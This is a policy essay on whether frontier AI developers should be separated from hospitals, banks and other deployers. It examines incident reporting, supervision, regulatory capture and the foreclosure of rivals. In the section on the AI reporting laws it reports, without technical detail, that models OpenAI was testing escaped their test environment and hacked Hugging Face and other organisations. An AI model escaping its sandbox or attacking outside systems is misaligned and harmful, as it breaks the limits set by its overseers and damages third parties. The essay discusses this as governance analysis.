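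The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this system can fail. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

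On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered MCAS repeatedly. The crew regained control by switching off the electric motor that MCAS used, and landed safely in Jakarta. Their entry in the maintenance log mentioned problems with the speed and altitude readings, but not the stall warning that had shaken the controls for most of the flight or how they had regained control. Engineers worked on the symptoms in the log and released the aircraft. It crashed the next morning with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board.

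The day before the crash, Lion Air pilots saw what MCAS did without knowing the system existed. Boeing, which knew about MCAS, didn't know about that flight. Neither passed on enough information for anyone to make the connection in time. Indonesia's accident investigators listed both the missing information in the manual and the incomplete log entry among the causes.

Separate ownership also gave Boeing a commercial reason to keep its customers' training requirements low. According to a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Drawing attention to a new flight-control system would have made that requirement more likely. An AI developer could face similar pressure if it promised a hospital that updates would never require retraining staff.

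An integrated Boeing might not have done better, because information didn't move reliably inside the company either. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and its chief technical pilot, who handled pilot training matters with the FAA, learned about part of the change only later, in a simulator.

The crash brought out the facts quickly, but knowing them did not prevent a second crash. Within two weeks, Boeing had described MCAS to the airlines, and American pilots had complained that it should have told them earlier. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

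### Device makers and hospitals

Medical devices are closer to the dosing example, because hospitals operate equipment that other companies make. In the United States, a manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days of learning about them, or within five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. A hospital has ten working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally only to the manufacturer. It doesn't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

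Congress gave hospitals these duties in 1990, partly because manufacturers weren't hearing about failures. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, had found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported.

Even when the law requires reports of medical device incidents, some are late or never filed. The FDA inspected 17 hospitals in 2016 and found that some had failed to report deaths or serious injuries, often because staff didn't know about the requirement. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined more than four million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. Only 71% had clearly arrived within 30 days, and about 9% arrived after more than six months. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates.

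Sometimes a product's manufacturer and its users both fail to report incidents. Between 2012 and 2015, contaminated duodenoscopes, flexible tubes for examining the upper gut, infected at least 250 patients worldwide. A Senate staff report found that the hospitals where infections occurred generally hadn't alerted federal regulators. The leading manufacturer, Olympus, pleaded guilty in 2018 to failing to file required reports on some of the infections and agreed to pay $85 million. Each hospital saw a few cases among patients who were already ill, while Olympus could see a pattern across several hospitals.

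The device rules might not cover the dosing tool. American law excludes some software that advises doctors, if they can independently review the reasons for its advice. If the rules did cover it, the hospital would report to the company that made the tool, which might be a contractor. The model's developer would then hear about the overdose only if the contractor passed the report on.

### Cruise's October 2023 crash

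Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors controlled, developed and operated its cars. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

When Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the day after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees already knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Staff played a video of the crash at the meeting but didn't mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it in the video. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator also left it out. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that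 employees had intended to deceive the DMV.

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the federal regulator and $112,500 to a state regulator. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

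This is the main danger of integration, since one company had all the facts and left out the worst one. But regulators discovered the omission in about three weeks, even though there was no separate operator. They had a video, a rule that required crash reports, and other agencies with which to compare information. Waymo also operates its own cars and publishes its crash data, so integration doesn't always lead to secrecy. A wrong dose would be easier to hide than a crash on a city street, because the only witnesses outside the company might be staff who mistook it for an ordinary complication.

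### What the AI rules require

The main AI reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union all require developers or other providers to do the reporting. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in amended form in March 2026. Most of the amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

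| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | A new state office | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027 |
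| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible fixes | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

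In both states the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police. In Europe, many developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that sets specific deadlines for Article 55's "undue delay", including ten days to report a death.

The wrong dose would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident in either state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the incidents that count include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model, if that loss causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve something like a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model that evades human control. A dosing tool that killed 60 patients through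 ordinary errors would probably still fall outside the definition. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute", so a developer could blame the contractor's software.

Europe's definition of a serious incident does include a single death or case of serious harm to health, so Article 55 might require the developer of a leading model to report the overdose if the developer heard about it and the model caused it. Article 73 requires the tool's provider to report serious incidents. But if the tool is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's device rules already require manufacturers to report injuries.

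Lawyers are also unsure how Article 55 applies when a model misbehaves inside the company that trained it. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report on that incident but may not require one on future incidents. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) cites cybersecurity as a warning, because the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents.

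California officials said the Hugging Face incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, then asked the state to extend the law to models in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company's proposed wording covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, so it would cover another Hugging Face incident but not a wrong dose.

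In November, a state report recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order dangerous models shut down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 53's narrower definition of an incident still applies.

### What operators don't have to pass on

Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that New York's RAISE Act doesn't regulate deployers as a separate group. California's SB 53 doesn't require them to report incidents either. Both states let any member of the public file a report, so a hospital or contractor could file one voluntarily. But New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the state office to review developers' reports and only permits it to review the public's, so an operator could report a fault and get no response.

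A December 2025 agreement between New York's governor and lawmakers would have let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company had modified its model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law's current reporting section omits that provision, although a developer can amend its report when it learns more. Neither version required the other company to supply the missing information.

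Open-weight models widen this gap. Khan's paper on OpenAI's framework notes that a developer can't observe incidents once other people run the model on their own machines. If a hospital downloaded a model to avoid depending on its developer, the developer wouldn't learn of faults that appeared there unless the hospital chose to report them.

The EU goes further than the American states. Once its high-risk rules apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. It must also tell them if it has reason to think using the system as instructed creates a risk. But if a contractor built the dosing tool, the contractor is the provider, and Article 73 doesn't require it to tell the model's developer. The contractor and a national authority could both learn of the overdose without the developer, the company that can correct the model,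 hearing about it.

Operators also learn a lot from errors that hurt nobody. If pharmacists catch 19 out of every 20 wrong doses, a hospital that reports only injuries will report at most one error in 20. The other 19 could have revealed the fault before anyone was harmed. No American AI law makes a hospital or contractor report how often staff override the tool, whether they have stopped trusting it for certain patients, or whether they have gone back to an older version. An integrated developer might see much of this in its own logs. A separation law could replace that information by requiring operators to send developers and the regulator a monthly count of overrides and the cases behind any sudden increase.

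### What has become public

The public can't read the reports that developers file in California or New York, because both states exempt them from public-records laws. California must start publishing annual, anonymised summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and New York's first is due in 2028. Other hospitals would learn little from a national or statewide total, because they need to know which version of which tool gave the wrong dose.

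Europe's record on incident reporting is confusing so far. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI filed even though the AI Act may not have required it. Yet according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security problem, the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

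The AI Office began sending formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about models that had hacked outside organisations. The office had already received documents that the companies volunteered but found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

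Most of what the public knows about incidents comes from the companies themselves. By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). California's attorney general subpoenaed the company and then sued it in November, alleging that weak safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

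Employees are another possible source, but they take a risk. Duball also relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One said they had been the company's contact for two outside groups reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

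A law separating developers from high-stakes deployers wouldn't have added a witness to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was testing the models internally. The other witness, the organisation the models attacked, could examine its own computer records. The law would add a witness when models are used in hospitals and banks, where the victim may have no such records.

A report is also only the start of an investigation. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents, but their laws don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a company must keep, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). By contrast, airliners carry flight recorders, and an accident board independent of the FAA examines them. To explain the wrong dose, investigators would need the exact version of the model, the patient data it received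 and the recommendation it gave. If the developer and deployer are separate companies, each might keep only its own part of this evidence, or they might delete their parts on different schedules. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short if a hospital takes a year to notice the pattern.

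## Whether regulators could oversee separated firms better

Good records help investigators explain an accident, but regulators also try to find faults before the faults cause much damage. Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to decide which small businesses get loans. A careless update could make the tool reject sound businesses or approve ones that can't repay. Bank examiners could look for the fault at the bank, the model's developer, or an independent contractor that runs the tool.

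### Decisions on paper

Separation would put more decisions in writing, as it did in Korean medicine. For example, a developer might want a bank to use a new version of its model by the end of the month, while an independent operator wants four more weeks of tests. The developer's contract with the operator would have to set how much notice the developer must give, who tests the new version and who pays if it fails. An examiner with the power to read the contract and later letters could check whether the operator objected to an update. Ofcom gets similar information about BT only because it requires monthly reports on executives' discussions.

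European financial supervisors already rely partly on records of contracts. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires EU financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's three financial authorities collected these registers as the first step in deciding which suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

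Separation could make the developer harder to find in such a register. A bank that buys its loan tool from the developer has a contract with it, but a bank that buys from a contractor may not. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that financial firms must consider their dependence on developers even when they deal only with another software supplier. The bank would have to ask which model the contractor uses, and ask again whenever the contractor switches.

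### Comparing operators of the same model

Suppose five contractors run loan tools on one model. An examiner tests each tool on the same 1,000 old loans to see how well it predicts which borrowers failed to repay. Four tools get about 80 wrong and the fifth gets 140. Since all five use the same model, the fifth contractor has probably made a mistake in its own instructions or data. If instead all five tools went from about 80 errors to about 120 after an update, the model would more likely be the cause.

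If the developer ran every bank's tool in the same way, an examiner would find it harder to tell a bad instruction from a bad model, because either fault could appear at every bank.

But the comparison requires only that several companies run tools on the model, and the developer could be one of them. The examiner could then also test whether developers run tools better or worse than independent contractors do, which nobody has been able to test for Waymo. A separation law would rule out this second test, because no developer would be running a tool.

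### What finance regulators can demand from suppliers

Banks have bought technology from outside companies for decades, so their regulators have had to decide how to oversee suppliers they don't license.

| Rules | What a supervisor can demand from the supplier | Position of AI developers in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | Nothing directly; banks should test suppliers' models | Generative AI is outside the guidance |
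| US Bank Service Company Act | Access to examine services it performs for a bank | Coverage depends on the service |
| UK critical third parties regime | Information, resilience checks and compliance with special rules | No specialist AI developer among nine designated firms |
| EU's DORA | Information, inspections and responses to recommendations | No specialist AI developer among 19 designated firms |

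In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which recommends "effective challenge". This means that experts should examine a model throughout its life, and should have enough independence and influence to get it changed. The agencies accept that a supplier may not share its code, data or methods, but they still think a bank should learn how the model works and compare its output with what happened.

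The guidance would be useful for the loan tool if it didn't exclude generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It is also not binding, and examiners won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under the expectations that apply to all their activities. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

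In 2023 the same agencies advised banks to check important suppliers carefully, negotiate rights to audit them and keep monitoring them. A community bank may have little power to negotiate such rights with a frontier developer. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 is stronger than this guidance because it lets regulators examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank had performed them itself. The Act probably covers whoever runs the loan tool, but it is less clear whether it covers the training of a general-purpose model that a contractor only pays to use. Separation could therefore weaken examiners' legal basis for questioning the developer by moving it one step further from the bank.

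Britain's Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if the supplier's failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named the first four in July 2026: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the broad principles that licensed financial firms follow.

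However, designation covers only the resilience of a supplier's services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), so it is not equivalent to a licence. Regulators could demand an explanation from a designated supplier if the loan tool stopped working at twenty banks. But if the tool kept working and rejected sound businesses, they would probably have to pursue the banks, which remain responsible for managing their suppliers.

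A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to *Government announces first critical third party designations* (Financial Institutions News, 2026). However, the five firms added on 17 November were BlackRock, Bloomberg and three suppliers of payment and other financial technology, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Google is a partial exception, since it trains frontier models and its cloud business is on both the British and EU lists. But the British government described it as a cloud provider, and oversight covers only its systemically important services to the financial sector.

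Under DORA, a lead overseer can inspect a critical supplier, recommend changes, and impose penalties if the supplier refuses to cooperate. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the service until the supplier deals with the risk. Because the authorities license the banks, they can influence a supplier they don't license. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives regulators over American cloud companies, even though the list of critical suppliers includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

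At a conference in Paris on 2 December, European officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify for designation in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who helps lead DORA oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the oversight regime. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) gives a similar account. A supplier can also volunteer, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. If OpenAI or Anthropic joined, supervisors could question it directly, whether or not it also ran its customers' tools.

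Direct oversight wouldn't solve the problem of many banks relying on one model. The European Central Bank recommends that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and prepare fallbacks with several suppliers, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*. Banks need these fallbacks whether or not they share an owner with the AI developer.

### Familiar firms and unanswered questions

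If a bank runs a loan tool itself, its examiners deal with a company they have known for years, whose business they understand and can restrict. Health regulators have a similar advantage with hospitals, as do energy regulators with electric utilities. But a new contractor running the tool may be as unfamiliar to these regulators as a frontier developer. A separation law would therefore give regulators this advantage only where banks, hospitals and utilities took over the tools themselves, which smaller institutions often couldn't do.

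Even a firm the regulator knows well may be unable to answer its questions. Suppose an examiner asks why a bank's loan tool has started rejecting more restaurants. The bank can show which applications the tool rejected, what data it used and how similar restaurants fared in the past, but not whether the developer changed the training data. To find out, the examiner has to ask the developer, and needs the legal power to compel a reply.

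Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan think this problem is worst for the most serious risks. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that a model may acquire a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving users, during training, and that users will usually have little ability to detect it. They also criticise a Texas bill that would have required businesses to assess the AI they used, because it would have made them answer technical questions that even expert researchers might be unable to answer.

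Separation also gives regulators more firms to examine. Suppose five developers run all their own high-stakes tools, and a regulator has 90 examiners, or 18 per developer. If a new law moved those tools to 40 contractors, the regulator would have an average of two examiners for each of the 45 companies. A small contractor needs less attention than a developer, but the regulator would still have to move some examiners away from the developers. DORA supervision shows how thin coverage can be. The EU authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors for 19 critical suppliers, though staff from national authorities join their examination teams.

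### Government testers and the June 2026 controls

Bank examiners can judge a loan tool by its results, but testing whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack takes different skills. In the United States this work falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024.

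Developers have given both bodies access to models by agreement. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. Fatima Khan points out that under this proposal CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's ability to finish evaluations on time. Khan also writes that the government lacks the model access, testing methods and specialist staff that such evaluations need.

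Separation would do little to ease this shortage. CAISI would have the same models to test, because the number of developers wouldn't change. Khan thinks the government could run the assessments itself because there are only about five frontier labs, and could perhaps do so faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Testing every hospital and bank tool built on those models would be a far bigger job, and sector regulators would have to do most of it.

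An executive order in early June 2026 called for a voluntary system in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

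The government stopped a leading developer from supplying its best models without changing who owned anything. Both an independent operator that relied on one of those models and Anthropic's own division would have needed a substitute for 19 days. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the decision was sound, and splitting up the companies wouldn't change that. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials still wouldn't disclose how the system worked.

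### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to regulate the company that develops frontier AI, instead of particular models or uses. They compare the company to a bank, where one failed process can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drugs, by contrast, don't usually become riskier after they leave the factory. Much of what can go wrong at a developer also isn't tied to any single model. For example, an employee might sabotage the company's security, or a foreign government might steal a training method.

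Their sample law would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They prefer a spending test to a test of the computing power used in training, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less. If a developer split its spending among several companies to stay below the limit, regulators could treat companies under common control as one, as they already do in banking. The duties could range from publishing safety information to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants.

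This plan does not require separation. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a developer that uses its own model to make money on the financial markets. The danger might come from the trading strategy or other systems as well as the model, and a regulator with authority over the whole company could examine all of these together. If an independent firm that spent $20 million on AI research did the trading instead, it would fall below the billion-dollar threshold, and financial regulators would have to oversee it. Separation could therefore reduce what the AI regulator is able to examine.

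*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a more detailed plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have begun or completed at least one very large training run. The government would set minimum safety standards, and a dedicated team of examiners would check each developer's practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. They would assess whether the developer follows its own safety plan and whether the plan is good enough.

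The government could also order a developer to halt a dangerous activity. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and they would need substantial evidence of severe harm. ARI says that, by contrast, the administration now regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria".

ARI's standards would apply to a covered model whoever uses it, including the developer, so this plan doesn't need separation either. But the plan lists only severe risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A loan tool that wrongly rejects restaurants wouldn't fall under any of them. ARI's examiners might know the model very well and still have no reason to look at how a bank uses it. Bank examiners would have to do that whether or not the firms were separated, preferably with help from the people who had already examined the developer.

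### Who has the regulator's ear

A regulator that examines a company for years may come to share its outlook, particularly if the regulator's staff hope to work there later. Economists call this regulatory capture. AI regulators are vulnerable to it because they depend on developers for knowledge. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical expertise. A developer would keep that advantage after selling its loan-tool business, since it would still know the most about the model.

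Separation might weaken the incentive to lobby. Suppose a looser testing rule would save the operators of loan tools $10 million a year, and a campaign for it would cost $3 million. A developer that ran every tool would gain all $10 million, so the campaign would pay for itself. If ten equal contractors ran the tools instead, each would gain $1 million, and none would pay for the campaign alone. Each might also hope the others would pay, a problem Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). But a trade association could solve this problem by collecting $300,000 from each contractor.

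Small businesses often organise successfully. Taiwan's doctors kept their profits from selling drugs, and South Korea's won large fee increases, even though many of them ran small clinics. Breaking up a large company therefore won't necessarily prevent regulatory capture, especially if the smaller companies all want the same rule.

Developers currently want different rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five companies. Anthropic wants an agency that can block dangerous models, while Google prefers an industry-funded body to which developers would certify their own compliance. Meta rejects review before release. OpenAI wants to strengthen CAISI but doesn't say whether CAISI should be able to stop a release, and Microsoft proposed licences in 2023. A regulator can therefore already hear competing arguments from integrated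 companies, though all five have an interest in rules that suit their own business.

ARI proposes more direct protections, including regular rotation of examiners and limits on moving between jobs examining a company and jobs at that company. If private auditors take on some of the work, developers would pay them through a fund that the regulator controls, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. These measures would also work with integrated companies.

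An independent contractor could still give examiners a second account of a bad update. But the contractor and the developer would probably make the same complaints about other matters, such as how often examiners should visit.

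## Prices, rivals and innovation

Separation could make AI tools more expensive, because two companies would each add a profit margin where one did before. But it could protect the independent toolmakers whose competition keeps prices down.

### The double markup

Suppose the number of units of triage that hospitals buy is 100 minus the price in dollars. Suppose also that running the model costs $20 per unit and operating the tool costs nothing extra. A single company with no competitors would charge $60 and sell 40 units, for a profit of $1,600. At $50 or $70, it would make $1,500.

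Suppose a separation law splits this company in two, and neither half has competitors. The operator earns most by setting its price halfway between what it pays the developer and $100. Knowing this, the developer earns most by charging the operator $60. The operator then charges hospitals $80, and they buy only 20 units.

| | One company | Two monopolists |
|---|---|---|
| Price to hospitals | $60 | $80 |
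| Units sold | 40 | 20 |
| Combined profit | $1,600 | $1,200 ($800 developer, $400 operator) |
| Value to hospitals beyond what they pay | $800 | $200 |

Both the hospitals and the companies are worse off. When the operator raises its price, it considers only its own lost sales, but each lost sale also costs the developer $40 of profit.

Competition at either stage removes the extra markup. If several operators run tools on the same model, the price returns to about the $60 that each pays the developer. If several developers sell equally good models, the operator pays about $20 and charges $60. With competition at both stages, the price falls towards $20 and hospitals buy about 80 units. Hospitals therefore gain much more from competition at both stages than from a merger of two monopolists.

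The two companies could also fix the problem by contract. The developer could charge $20 per unit, just enough to cover its costs, plus a fixed fee of $1,000 a year. The operator would then charge hospitals $60, earn $1,600 before the fee and keep $600. Both would make more than they did as separate monopolists charging by the unit. But a new operator that doesn't know how many hospitals it will win may be unable to risk a large fixed fee, and the fee favours big operators over small ones.

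### Why a developer might cut off a rival

The main competition argument for separation is the risk of foreclosure, in which a supplier harms its downstream rivals by denying, degrading or overpricing something they need. Suppose a developer makes $2 per patient when it sells model access to an independent triage contractor and $5 per patient when its own division runs the tool. The contractor's hospitals see one million patients a year.

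Cutting off the contractor would cost the developer $2 million. The developer would gain $1.5 million if hospitals with 30% of the patients moved to its own triage division, and $3 million if hospitals with 60% moved. The cut-off would therefore be profitable if hospitals with more than 40% of the patients moved. A separated developer would have no triage division, so it would lose the full $2 million.

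Barnett's reply, that a monopolist can already collect its profit through the API price, assumes that nothing limits that price. A developer with competitors can't charge whatever it likes for access, so it may earn more by taking over its customers' business. A customer can also become a competitor. Harvey, which makes legal software, and the programming tool Cursor have begun training their own models, according to *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, 龙's Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information.

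According to the same account, Anthropic weakened its Fable model on cybersecurity tasks for safety reasons, but developers don't have to weaken the models inside their own applications. A customer may not be able to tell whether such a restriction prevents misuse, protects the developer's own product, or both.

### Windsurf and later cut-offs

Anthropic's decision to cut off the coding startup Windsurf is the best-documented case. Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million by April 2025, and its default model was an Anthropic model it had adapted. OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion, and in early May the press reported a deal.

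Less than a month later, before any official announcement, Anthropic told Windsurf it would end the startup's access to Claude 3 Sonnet models within five days. Ramzanali and Rajan write that some frustrated users left for competing tools. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

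OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf, partly because the startup worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect Windsurf's product. Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and other leaders, and another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. By November 2025, Windsurf offered more than 20 models, including Anthropic's.

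Anthropic may also have wanted to protect Claude Code, the competing tool it had launched in February 2025. A ban on developers selling programming tools would have removed that motive. If Anthropic only wanted to avoid supplying OpenAI, though, it would have had the same reason without Claude Code. In hospitals, a separation law would address both motives, because it would stop Anthropic from running a triage tool and OpenAI from buying a triage contractor.

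In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. According to Brookings, OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to help train and test its model. Both cases are weaker evidence of foreclosure than the Windsurf case, because Anthropic was refusing to help competing developers improve their models.

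On 28 August 2026, OpenAI also gave notice that it would stop supplying a toolmaker, Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. But OpenAI also sells a competing programming tool, Codex. Cursor already offered at least one substitute, Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI business, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

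These cases show that developers are willing to cut off customers when a competitor is involved, sometimes with very little notice, though none of the cases concerned a hospital, bank or power grid.

### How concentrated the market is

A cut-off hurts most when the customer has few other suppliers. The most detailed estimates of developers' market shares come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November, shows a large shift in these shares in one year.

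| Share of business spending on model APIs | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

The top two developers' combined share rose from 67% to 86%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. These three shares alone give about 2,800 for 2025 and 4,100 for 2026. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

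These figures draw on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). Other surveys give different rankings. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by a16z, another venture capital firm, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, although Anthropic and Google were gaining. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for building AI agents. Of these, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's.

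The market leader has also changed. OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023, but by mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic ahead by 32% to 25%, measured by usage instead of spending. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) predicted that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, because training is expensive and each extra use costs little. It also warned that a developer could extend its power to the businesses that use its model. The market has become more concentrated since last year, but no developer has a monopoly.

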